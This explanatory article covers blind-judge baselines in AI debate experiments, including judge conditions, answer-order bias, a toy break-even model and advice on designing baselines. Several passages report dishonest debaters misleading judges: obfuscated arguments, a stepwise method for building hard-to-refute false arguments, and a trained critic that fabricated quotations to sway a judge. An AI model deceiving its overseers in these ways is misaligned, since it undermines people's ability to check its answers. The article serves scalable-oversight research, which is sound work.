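# Blind-judge baselines in AI debate experiments

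## What a debate experiment compares

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than whoever checks their answers. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a source of training signal for tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. Researchers now class it as a form of scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

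A debate experiment tests this on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. They count how often a judge picks the right answer with and without reading a debate, and credit the difference to the debate. Without the debate, the judge might see only the question and the answer choices, a single proposed answer, or one side's argument, and each of these gives a different number to subtract.

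### The debate protocol

In the 2018 proposal, two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner. The game is zero-sum (one agent's win is the other's loss), so a debater benefits from exposing any false claim its opponent makes. The proposal depends on the assumption that telling a lie is harder than refuting one.

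The agents in that game may choose any answer they like, including the same one. In most experiments, the experimenter instead assigns the correct answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. Irving and colleagues did this too, reasoning that if an honest player can beat any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained until it plays optimally should end up honest.

### The first experiment: six pixels of a digit

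Language models were too weak to debate at the time, according to Quanta Magazine, so Irving and colleagues used images instead of words in the first test. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random non-black pixels. It identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when shown six random pixels of a new image. A judge trained on four pixels was right 48.2 percent of the time.

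They then froze the judge and let two debaters pick the pixels. Both debaters see the whole image. Each declares a digit, one of them truthfully, and they take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six (or four). The debater whose digit the judge rates as more likely wins. The liar can't fake pixels but can pick misleading ones. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post on the same work, shows a liar passing off a 5 as a 6 by tracing the curve at the bottom, and an honest opponent answering with pixels at the top right, where most 6s have none.

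In this experiment, a search procedure played the debaters, simulating 10,000 continuations before every move with full access to the judge. The scoring also favored the liar, because the experimenters played out all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. The honest debater still won on 88.9 percent of images when six pixels were revealed and 85.2 percent when four were.

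The abstract reports that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. This comparison overstates the gain because the judge given random pixels chose among ten digits, with a chance level (the accuracy of pure guessing) of about 10 percent, while the judge in the debate chose between two. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar doesn't commit to a digit, the judge picks from all ten, and the liar wins if the judge picks wrong. The honest debater won 74.4 percent of these debates with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. It is fairer to compare these figures with the random-pixel accuracies of 59.4 and 48.2 percent, which puts the gains at 15 and 11.5 percentage points instead of the headline 29.5 and 37.

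The baseline judge in this experiment was also not blind. It saw as many pixels as the debate judge, but they were chosen at random. The experiment therefore measures how much more the judge benefits from pixels selected by two adversaries than from the same number of random pixels. A judge with no pixels would have scored near 10 percent, and debate's advantage over that baseline would have looked much larger.

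### One trial with language models

Later experiments moved to text. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran what has become the standard trial in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. It starts with a question from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, about a science-fiction story of roughly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The experimenters keep only the correct answer choice and the most tempting wrong one.

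Two copies of one language model get the full story, and each defends one of the answers. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words each at the same time, so neither sees the other's argument until the next round. They may quote the story, and a tool marks each quotation that matches the text exactly. The judge has not read the story and is told to trust only the marked quotations. After reading the transcript, the judge picks an answer. Because model judges tend to favour whichever debater comes first (or second), Khan and colleagues had them judge every debate twice, with the order swapped. The judge's accuracy is the share of correct picks over hundreds of questions.

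Experiments commonly cut the answer choices from four to two, which changes more than the chance level. Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* points out that with four choices the judge would read four arguments and so probably learn a good deal more about the passage.

A judge can also give probabilities instead of choosing one answer. In the main experiment of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people took every role, and the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided when to stop. The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. Before any deduction, a judge who gives the correct answer 50 percent scores −1, and one who gives it 90 percent scores about −0.15. An extra round is worth requesting only if the judge expects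 it to improve this score by more than 0.05.

Recent work often uses a different debate format, in which one model writes its own solution, a second model, the critic, assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, train models this way on mathematics problems, and the critic's reward rises as the judge's confidence in the solution falls. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree with solutions it assesses as correct.

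### What each judge sees

The blind judge sees only the question and the answer choices. Khan and colleagues included one partly to check for contamination, since a model that had seen the stories in its training data might answer without help.

The source-text judge, by contrast, reads the whole passage. Its performance shows roughly how well anyone could do with the information the debaters have, so it is an upper reference point rather than a competitor to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran both judges alongside debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

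In consultancy, a single AI, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent, and in the usual form the judge can question it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score 50 percent. They doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge would read about as much per round as in a debate. Researchers disagree about whether a consultant forced to argue falsely half the time is a fair control, and some experiments use open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give.

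The answer-only judge is the baseline for the critic form of debate. It sees the question and one proposed answer and decides whether that answer is correct, while the debate judge also sees the critic's text. The proposed answer may contain more than a final result. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 mathematics experiment, the judge reads a worked solution that the model has been trained to make convincing, so the baseline already includes some persuasion.

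| Judge | What the judge sees | What the judge decides | Names in the papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The question and the answer choices | Which answer is right | "Naive" (Khan and colleagues); "QA without article", a form of direct QA (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) |
| Answer-only | The question and one proposed answer | Whether that answer is correct | "Opening-only consultancy" (Elasky and colleagues); "RLAIF-A" (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) |
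| Consultancy | The question, the answer choices and one AI's case for one of them | Which answer is right | "Consultancy" |
| Debate | The question, the answers at issue and the arguments of both sides | Which answer is right, or whether the proposed one is | "Debate" |
| Source-text | The question, the answer choices and the full passage | Which answer is right | "Expert" (Khan and colleagues); "QA with article" (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) |

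Some experiments get the blind answer and the debate answer from the same judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked each judge to choose between two statements, showed the debate, and asked again. The first answer serves as the blind baseline, though the judge giving it is about to answer again.

### Names that mislead

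"Naive judge", "direct QA" (question answering) and "blind judge" usually refer to the same condition, in which a judge gets the question and the answer choices but no help. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small rerun of Khan and colleagues' experiment, labels that condition "Blind".

In papers on images, "blind" means that the judge can't see the picture, not that it hasn't read the debate. In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two "sighted" models that can see a picture argue about it before a "blind" judge that handles only text. The judge reads the entire debate, along with each debater's description of the picture. It is therefore a debate judge in the table's terms, and the paper's baseline is the accuracy of the sighted models before any debate. The OpenAI post on the digit game uses the word in the same way, calling its judge blind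 except for the pixels that the debaters reveal.

In a further variant, from work on fact-checking, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges that look for errors in an answer with and without the source document, and calls the judge without it blind. This is close to an answer-only judge. The blind judges wrongly flagged 73 to 80 percent of the text of error-free answers, compared with 25 to 57 percent when the same judges had the source.

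Elasky and colleagues use "direct QA" for a model solving the task from scratch, such as by writing a program or filling in a grid, with no candidate answers to choose from. This measures how hard the task is for the model. It is not a baseline for the judge, because the judge in their experiment marks a finished answer right or wrong.

### Two kinds of gap

A debate experiment tests supervision only if the debaters have some advantage over the judge. The digit game and the story questions create an information gap, in which the debaters can see something the judge cannot. Irving and colleagues used this gap as a stand-in for greater ability because in 2018 no system was generally better than people at the tasks in question. They described the substitution as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

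An information gap is easy to create and verify. The judge can even be the more capable model. Adhikari and Lapata's judge has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and their debaters have about 7 billion each, but the judge depends on the debaters because it cannot see images.

In an experiment with a capability gap, the judge and debaters see the same material, but the judge is worse at the task. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that this is closer to the situation debate is meant for, and they added mathematics, logic and science questions. These questions have no hidden text, so there is no source-text judge. The gap has to be measured, because a bigger or newer model is not automatically better at a given task. Elasky and colleagues first tested each model alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, the debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5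 percent and the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, there was no such gap at the start. The judge could solve about 66 percent of the problems, and the model in training started slightly below that and overtook the judge only as training went on.

How well a blind judge can do depends greatly on which of the two gaps the experiment uses. When the answer lies in a story the judge has never read, a blind judge can do little more than guess. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 percent before the debate began in 91 percent of cases. When the judge can see the whole problem, a blind judge can work on it and may do well without hearing any arguments.

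Even when the text is hidden from the judge, it is risky to assume that blind accuracy is 50 percent instead of measuring it. Khan and colleagues found 48 percent for blind model judges but 60 percent for blind human judges, who presumably picked up clues from the wording of the questions and choices. Blind accuracy can also fall below chance. In the study by Carro and colleagues, human judges chose the true statement only 41.3 percent of the time before the debate, on topics where the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start from a false general belief.

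An answer-only judge can be right more than 50 percent of the time while ignoring the evidence. The debater Qwen3.5-122B solves about 74 percent of the programming problems that Elasky and colleagues used, so at that rate a judge who approved every solution would be right about 74 percent of the time. They therefore score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to a score for correct solutions and a score for incorrect ones. Each score combines how many of those solutions the judge identifies with how often it is right when it gives that verdict.

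## Why seeing the debate should help, and when it should not

For a debate judge to come out more accurate than a blind judge, four things have to be true:

- The transcript carries information that the judge lacks.
- Checking a flaw that someone has pointed out is easier than solving the problem.
- The honest debater can expose more real flaws than the dishonest one can invent.
- The judge uses what it reads.

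### New facts, or only new reasoning

When there is an information gap, almost anything the debaters quote is new to the judge, but how much the judge learns depends on the debaters. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human debaters revealed only 3.5 percent of the story on average, but each round still moved the judge 0.09 bits toward the correct answer (going from 50 percent to certainty is one bit). With GPT-4 debating, the figure was 0.00. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round, and 35 percent of its quotations repeated earlier ones. Judges may still have learned something from GPT-4, because a measure in bits penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that a few can cancel many small gains.

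When there is only a capability gap, the transcript mostly adds reasoning that the judge could have done alone with unlimited time. The debate therefore helps only when it supplies reasoning the judge would have skipped or got wrong. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage in story experiments shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

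### What an ideal reasoner would gain

There is a simple argument that more information can't hurt. Suppose that a judge gives answer *a* the probability P(a) before the debate and P(a | T) after reading a transcript T. A blind judge picks the likeliest answer and expects to be right with probability max P(a). A debate judge picks the likeliest answer after reading. For an ideal reasoner, the probabilities after reading average out to the probabilities before, taken over all the transcripts it might see, and so

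E[max P(a | T)] ≥ max P(a).

Suppose the judge starts out 60 percent confident in answer A. Half of the possible transcripts would raise this to 90 percent, and the other half would lower it to 30, so the average is still 60. But the judge now picks A in the first case and is right 90 percent of the time, and picks B in the second and is right 70 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. If no transcript could change its choice, its accuracy would stay at 60 percent. The judge can't expect to do worse than that, because it can always ignore the transcript.

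The guarantee holds on average, so even an ideal judge will sometimes read a debate and switch to the wrong answer. The guarantee also assumes that the judge knows how the debaters choose what to say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considers a judge who lacks this knowledge, treats arguments as independent evidence, and ignores that the debaters selected them to win.

The judge in Irving and colleagues' digit game, trained only on random pixels, had this weakness. Its mistakes on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies in debate clustered on two digits, with a 5 passing as an 8, for example, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. An honest debater could have refuted "8" by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would be white, but the rules didn't allow it.

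### Checking a flaw instead of solving the problem

Irving and colleagues borrow their main theoretical argument from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge can solve some problems quickly by itself (the class P). For others, it can't find the answer but can quickly check one with supporting evidence (NP). Debate extends this series by adding steps. Alice offers an answer, Bob objects, Alice replies, and each extra step lets the same limited judge settle harder questions. If the number of steps can grow in reasonable proportion to the size of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

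Their example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. She also has to state how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. By doing some additions and one easy test, the judge has caught an error in a count it could never have done itself.

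Under this protocol, the judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument, but the debate has to continue until it reaches something the judge can check. In another example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stops the debate before Bob's answer chooses Alaska for a bad reason. In the Michael experiment, human judges had stopped after one round in 25 percent of the debates they got wrong.

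Whether people can check the final step is less clear when the subject is foreign to them. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A reader who has never met these terms could still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. They say that whether real judges do this reliably is an empirical question, and that the complexity results are only analogies. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, for example, Bob has to know the true count for every range that Alice mentions.

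### Telling a lie and refuting one

Honest debaters are supposed to have an advantage because lies are hard to keep consistent. Irving and colleagues built a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, argue about it to a judge who can't see it, and may each reveal a single pixel. If the honest player points to the cat's green eye, the liar has to invent another explanation, perhaps that the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player can reply that grass would continue above or below that spot, and the liar then needs a further story that agrees with the first. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game. Irving and colleagues did not test this formally, though, and a photograph contains unusually many facts that could contradict a lie.

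Other questions favour the dishonest debater. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes a claim that is true only if each of K separate features is present. The honest debater has to reveal all K without the opponent's help, so the judge never sees the full proof if the debate is too short. A dishonest debater can also stall with a misleading point that takes a long time to disprove, until the judge runs out of patience. The judge may also find each new argument so persuasive that they always side with whoever spoke last.

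The debater attacking a correct answer can invent flaws, too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which model-written critiques helped people find errors in summaries and code, but the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Training can make this worse. Kenton and colleagues (2026) describe a critic that routinely fabricated quotations and swayed the judge with them.

A debater is rewarded for persuading the judge, and some researchers would rather change this reward than rely on the opponent to keep the debater honest. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had models work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence on it. Non-expert model judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with standard debate. This suggests that the adversarial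 format made the judges less accurate, but since they saw a transcript in both cases, it doesn't settle whether a blind judge would have done better or worse than either.

### Obfuscated arguments

The most serious theoretical objection is that an argument can contain a flaw that nobody can easily find. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people on physics questions and repeatedly encountered such arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false and that at least one step must therefore be wrong, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

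They also describe how a dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing which of its claims are false. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim is true and implies their answer, then support the claim in the same way, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater either happens to be defending something true or has accumulated many false claims that the argument lets them assume.

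Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number too large to factor in practice, although a standard test shows that it has factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger, so it has none. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, they could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn that the test is much easier to verify than the factors are to find. In their physics debates, they found no comparable way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

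A long argument with a hidden flaw is hard for the judge to reject because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. The dishonest debater can claim that a correct argument must contain a mistake somewhere, which is the same complaint the honest debater makes about a flawed one. Spot checks help very little. If one of an argument's 100 steps is false, checking a step at random finds it one time in 100. Finding each step convincing is not enough either, because a judge who is 99 percent sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37 percent sure that all of them hold.

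An honest debater can have difficulty explaining how they know the answer. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this is because an AI system's own reasoning may be short, while a version that a person could check step by step is too long for the system to produce. In classic protocols, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses, so *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for the dishonest side to force a draw.

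*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has since made progress on this. In its protocol, one debater breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Under certain assumptions about stability, the honest side can then win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give a simpler protocol and illustrate stability with an example. Alice claims that most papers in a field support some statement. If she says that two thirds do, and the statement is false, then at least a sixth of all the papers must be mislabelled. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random and has a one in four chance of catching a false label. Ten such checks would catch her about 94 percent of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support it,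 a single false label is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob has to check all 50. Under the protocol, Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is this fragile.

The protocol therefore excludes fragile arguments, including correct ones. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better without assuming more about how people judge. How much this matters depends on how many important questions have sturdy arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions lack them.

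In short debates about stories, obfuscation seems to be rare. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of error, often more than one per debate, in the roughly two dozen human debates where the judge chose wrongly. Only 4 percent of these debates were hard for an attentive judge to follow. In 46 percent, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, which reflects a lack of skill. But an argument about a few thousand words of science fiction is unlikely to contain a flaw that nobody can find, so these figures are weak evidence about debates on harder subjects.

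### Judges who do not use what they read

The same error analysis found that in 38 percent of the debates the judge got wrong, the judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29 percent, the dishonest debater exploited a false intuition the judge already had. Irving and colleagues had worried about this second problem in 2018, since people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

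In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people difficult questions that GPT-4 answers correctly 75 percent of the time and told them the model was usually right. Half the participants read arguments for both answers before talking with the model. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong but gave them no overall advantage. In a second study, people grew more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were false.

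Carro and colleagues directly measured how a debate affects judges' prior beliefs. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after they read a debate. Language models were less consistent. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, which is about chance. Carro and colleagues also tested models with a true or a false general belief written into their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent with a false belief and rose from 91.4 to 93.4 percent with a true one, so in both cases it moved further toward the belief it was given. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 percent with the false belief. These figures probably overstate how much models resist changing their own beliefs, since a model may treat a belief in its instructions as a role to play.

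A more capable judge should make better use of a debate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, rated models separately as judges and as debaters from their win rates, as in chess. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better as debaters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings changed little with capability. The TruthfulQA result fits the expectation, but a more capable judge also knows more answers before the debate starts, and a rating based on wins can't separate that knowledge from better use of the debate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a weak model may be too limited to reason about the arguments at all, which would make its verdicts very noisy.

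### A toy model of the break-even point

A small model shows how these premises combine. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. There are two answers, one right and one wrong. After reading the debate, the judge finds a credible flaw in the wrong answer with probability *t* (for a true flaw) and in the right answer with probability *f* (for a false one), independently of each other. If exactly one answer looks flawed, the judge picks the other. If both do, or neither does, the judge falls back on its own opinion, which is right with the blind accuracy *b*. This gives

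accuracy = t(1 − f) + [tf + (1 − t)(1 − f)]b.

Suppose b = 0.6, t = 0.7 and f = 0.2. In 56 percent of cases the judge finds a flaw only in the wrong answer, and in 6 percent it finds one only in the right answer. In the remaining 38 percent it relies on its own opinion, which is right 60 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.56 + 0.38 × 0.6 = 0.788, a gain of almost 19 percentage points. If the dishonest debater is instead as good at inventing flaws as the honest one is at exposing them, with t = f = 0.5, accuracy is 0.55, which is lower than the 0.6 the judge would achieve without reading the debate.

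To find the break-even point, call the debate decisive when exactly one answer looks flawed. This happens with probability D = t(1 − f) + f(1 − t). Subtracting b from the accuracy leaves

gain = t(1 − f) − Db,

which is positive only if t(1 − f)/D is greater than b. The left side is how often the judge is right when the debate is decisive. Debate helps, then, if its decisive verdicts are right more often than the blind judge is. It isn't enough for them to be right more often than chance.

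A strong blind judge makes this much harder, as the same four debates show when b is 0.6 and when it is 0.9:

| t | f | How often the debate is decisive | How often a decisive verdict is right | Accuracy if b = 0.6 | Accuracy if b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 62% | 90.3% | 78.8% | 90.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 60% | 87.5% | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% | 50% | 58.2% | 82.8% |

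The debate that added almost 19 points for the weaker judge adds 0.2 for the stronger one. If f rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the weaker judge still gains 16.5 points, but the stronger one loses 1.5. With t at 0.7, debate stops helping the weaker judge (b = 0.6) once a false flaw appears in the right answer about 61 percent of the time. For the stronger judge (b = 0.9), that threshold is about 21 percent.

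The last row roughly represents obfuscation, in which neither side can show the judge much and the judge mostly relies on its own opinion. A real judge might do worse, because a long, unrefuted argument can look like a good one.

An ideal reasoner would not fall below b in any of these rows, because it would know how often the debaters invent flaws and would overrule its own opinion only when a flaw was strong enough evidence. The judge in the model loses accuracy because it trusts every decisive debate, whatever it believed before.

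The model also assumes that all questions are equally hard. In practice, the flaws that are easy to expose may be in wrong answers that a blind judge would reject anyway. The fair comparison is therefore with blind accuracy on the questions where the debate is decisive, which may be well above the blind average. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate similarly helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

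Debate has little room to improve judges that are already accurate, as two judges in the Carro experiment illustrate. With no added beliefs, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were both right about 85 percent of the time before the debate. Afterwards, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79.0 percent of the time. The gain was barely statistically significant (p = .044), and the loss narrowly missed significance (p = .068).

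## Setting up the blind judge

The blind judge shows what the debate judge would have answered without the debate. If the two conditions differ in any other way, for example because one uses a newer model or an easier set of questions, the experimenter can't tell how much of the measured gain came from the debate.

### Same model, same questions

Both judges should be the same version of the same model. Kenton and colleagues did this in 2024 by running each of four judge models with and without debate. A similar model is not a safe substitute, because models differ in which way they err as well as how often. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, a Qwen judge and a Gemini judge tended to accept wrong solutions when they saw no arguments, while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct ones.

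Companies also change which model a name refers to, so it is best to run both conditions at about the same time. Khan and colleagues published exact model identifiers and the dates of their runs. They ran both the blind and debate conditions on 10 January 2024 for the questions they also used with people.

The blind judge and the debate judge should answer the same questions, but their question sets can end up different when some runs don't finish. Suppose the debate judge's replies exceed the length limit mostly on hard questions. If the experimenter drops those questions from the debate condition only, the debate judge has an easier test. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by comparing formats only on questions that had a valid result in all of them.

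### The answer options

The blind judge and the debate judge also have to choose among the same number of options. A judge who knows the answer to 20 percent of the questions and guesses on the rest scores 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40 percent, with four options and 0.2 + 0.8/2, or 60 percent, with two. If the blind judge has four options and the debate judge has two, the debate would seem to add 20 points even if the judge learned nothing from it. The headline figures for the digit game had this fault. Published benchmark scores are also a poor baseline, because they usually come from the full set of options.

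An experimenter who cuts the options to two also has to decide which wrong answer to keep, or write a new one. The blind score depends heavily on this choice.

| Questions | Where the wrong option came from | What might help a blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (science-fiction stories) | Annotators named the most tempting wrong choice | Little, by design |
| MMLU and GPQA (academic subjects) | A random wrong choice from the original question | The wrong choice may be implausible |
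| BoolQ (Wikipedia articles) | The answer is yes or no, so there is only one | General knowledge |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | A model wrote a program that gives the wrong result | Visible mistakes in the program |
| PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles) | A script negated the statements in the correct reasoning | An unusual number of "nots" |

Khan and colleagues chose tempting wrong options partly because models trained to be honest often concede when they have to defend an absurd answer, which reveals the right answer to the judge. Tempting options also make the blind judge's task harder. Another of their filters has the same effect: it kept a question only if fewer than half of the annotators given 45 seconds with the story answered it correctly.

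Both judges answer the same questions, so these filters don't bias the comparison. But the filters favour questions where a first impression is misleading, so debate probably has more room to help than it would on ordinary questions. A blind score on one set of pairs is also a poor guide to the score on another, even when both sets come from the same benchmark.

### Both answer orders

Khan and colleagues judged every debate in both orders because of position bias, which affected all their model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo most of all. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns it into a chat assistant, was so biased that it always predicted option A.

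A judge who knows half the answers and picks the first option for the rest scores 100 percent if the correct answer always comes first and 50 percent if it always comes second. If every question is asked in both orders, the judge averages 75 percent, the same as a judge who knows half the answers and guesses at random on the others.

Asking each question in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that randomizing the order instead gave about the same average accuracy, with slightly more variance. Random order is therefore enough for a large set of questions. With only a few dozen, using both orders is worthwhile, because random ordering could easily put the correct answer first more often than second.

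A fixed answer order is not acceptable. Khan and colleagues used both orders for their main results, but their single-order runs always put the correct answer first, according to Kenton and colleagues, who asked them. Kenton and colleagues also found that position bias was often stronger in debate than in the other formats, so the error from a fixed order would not cancel out in a comparison with a blind judge.

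To reverse the order of the options, the experimenter only has to swap the two options for the blind judge, but must also swap the speeches in the debate condition. Khan and colleagues reused each transcript with the debaters swapped, which works only if the debaters never mention their own letter or name. Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate for each order.

A judge who picks A both times is right once and wrong once, so the score for that question is one half. Kenton and colleagues averaged the two scores for each question before calculating error bars, so that the two answers didn't count as independent results.

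### A forced choice in the same format

A blind judge asked about a story it hasn't read may reasonably reply that it can't tell. If the scoring script counts this reply as a wrong answer, the baseline can fall below chance. For example, a judge that refuses 20 percent of the questions and guesses correctly on half of the others scores 40 percent. A debate judge has arguments to read and may never refuse, so even if it only guesses, it scores 50 percent and the debate appears to add 10 points.

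Khan and colleagues' prompt instructed the blind judge to always choose an answer, even when unsure. Kenton and colleagues prompted theirs for the answer most likely to be correct, and also checked for invalid replies, which were rare. If the judge still refuses some questions, the experimenter can score each refusal as a guess, worth one half when there are two options, and report the number of refusals in each condition. Dropping those questions would leave mostly the ones the blind judge was confident enough to answer.

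Both judges should answer in the same format and get the same instruction about whether to reason first. Kenton and colleagues wrote two versions of each judge prompt, one asking for only the answer and the other for an explanation followed by the answer. Every version ends with the same answer format.

Khan and colleagues' prompts match less closely. Their blind and debate judges both reason before answering, but the blind judge is addressed as a "super-intelligent AI" and the debate judge as an "expert judge". The source-text judge is also addressed as a "super-intelligent AI", but has to answer without reasoning. These differences may not have affected the results, but they are easy to avoid.

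The wording of the judge's prompt can matter a great deal. When Elasky and colleagues gave one of their judges a simpler prompt, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the judge improved in consultancy and hardly changed in debate. About half of the original advantage therefore came from a prompt that suited the consultancy baseline badly.

A blind prompt could have the same problem, especially if nobody has tried to improve it. Khan and colleagues repeatedly revised their debate judge's prompt, partly because early versions led the judge to trust fake quotations as much as real ones. An experimenter who puts this much work into the debate prompt should also try several blind prompts and report the best.

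### Tasks without answer options

In the critic form of debate, the judge may have no options to choose from. The closest equivalent to a blind judge is then the answer-only judge, because it answers the same question about the same solution as the debate judge. It isn't completely blind, since it needs to see the solution in order to judge it.

The judge's score when solving the task alone can't replace the blind-judge baseline, partly because the chance levels differ. In ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a random grid is almost never correct, but a random guess about whether a finished grid is correct will be right half the time. Using Gemini 3 Flash's solo score of 12.5 percent as the baseline would therefore credit debate with 37.5 percentage points that random guessing could produce.

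Models are also usually better at checking a solution than at producing one. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' pairs solved 60 to 74 percent of the tasks alone but correctly judged 76 to 91 percent of proposed solutions. A comparison between solving alone and judging after a debate would count this difference as part of the gain from debate.

Most of the other rules still apply. Both judges should assess the same solutions, because a different set might contain more wrong ones. There are no options to reorder, but a judge may still favour "correct" or "incorrect", just as it can favour option A. It therefore helps to report separately how often each judge accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects right ones.

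### Blind accuracy above chance

A blind judge that scores well above 50 percent on two-option questions may be answering some of them from prior knowledge. Kenton and colleagues warn about this with BoolQ, whose factual questions a model can often answer without the article. This knowledge is legitimate because the judge would also have it in real use, so debate should be credited only with the accuracy it adds.

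The judge may also have memorised the test, which would make it look more capable than it would be on new questions. Khan and colleagues found that blind model judges scored 48 percent, which gives no sign of memorisation but is only weak evidence against it. The wrong options were so tempting that a judge with no memory of the stories might have scored lower, and a little memory could have made up the difference. A model might also recall a story only after reading a quotation from it in the debate, which no blind test can detect.

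The wording of the options can also give the answer away, for example if the correct option is longer or more carefully qualified. In PrOntoQA, a script made the wrong options by changing "is" to "is not" or the reverse, so a judge might do well just by choosing the option that sounds more natural. Such clues apparently didn't help Khan and colleagues' blind models, but they may have helped the human judges in the same study.

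An experimenter can check for these causes with a few inexpensive tests:

- Remove the question and show the judge only the options, in both orders. A score clearly above chance means that the options reveal the answer or that the model remembers them.
- Score simple rules that need no model, such as always choosing the longer option or the one with fewer negatives.
- Reword the question and options without changing their meaning. Real knowledge should survive this, while exact memory of the test should help less.
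- Write some new questions after the model's training data ends, and compare its blind score on them with its score on the old ones.

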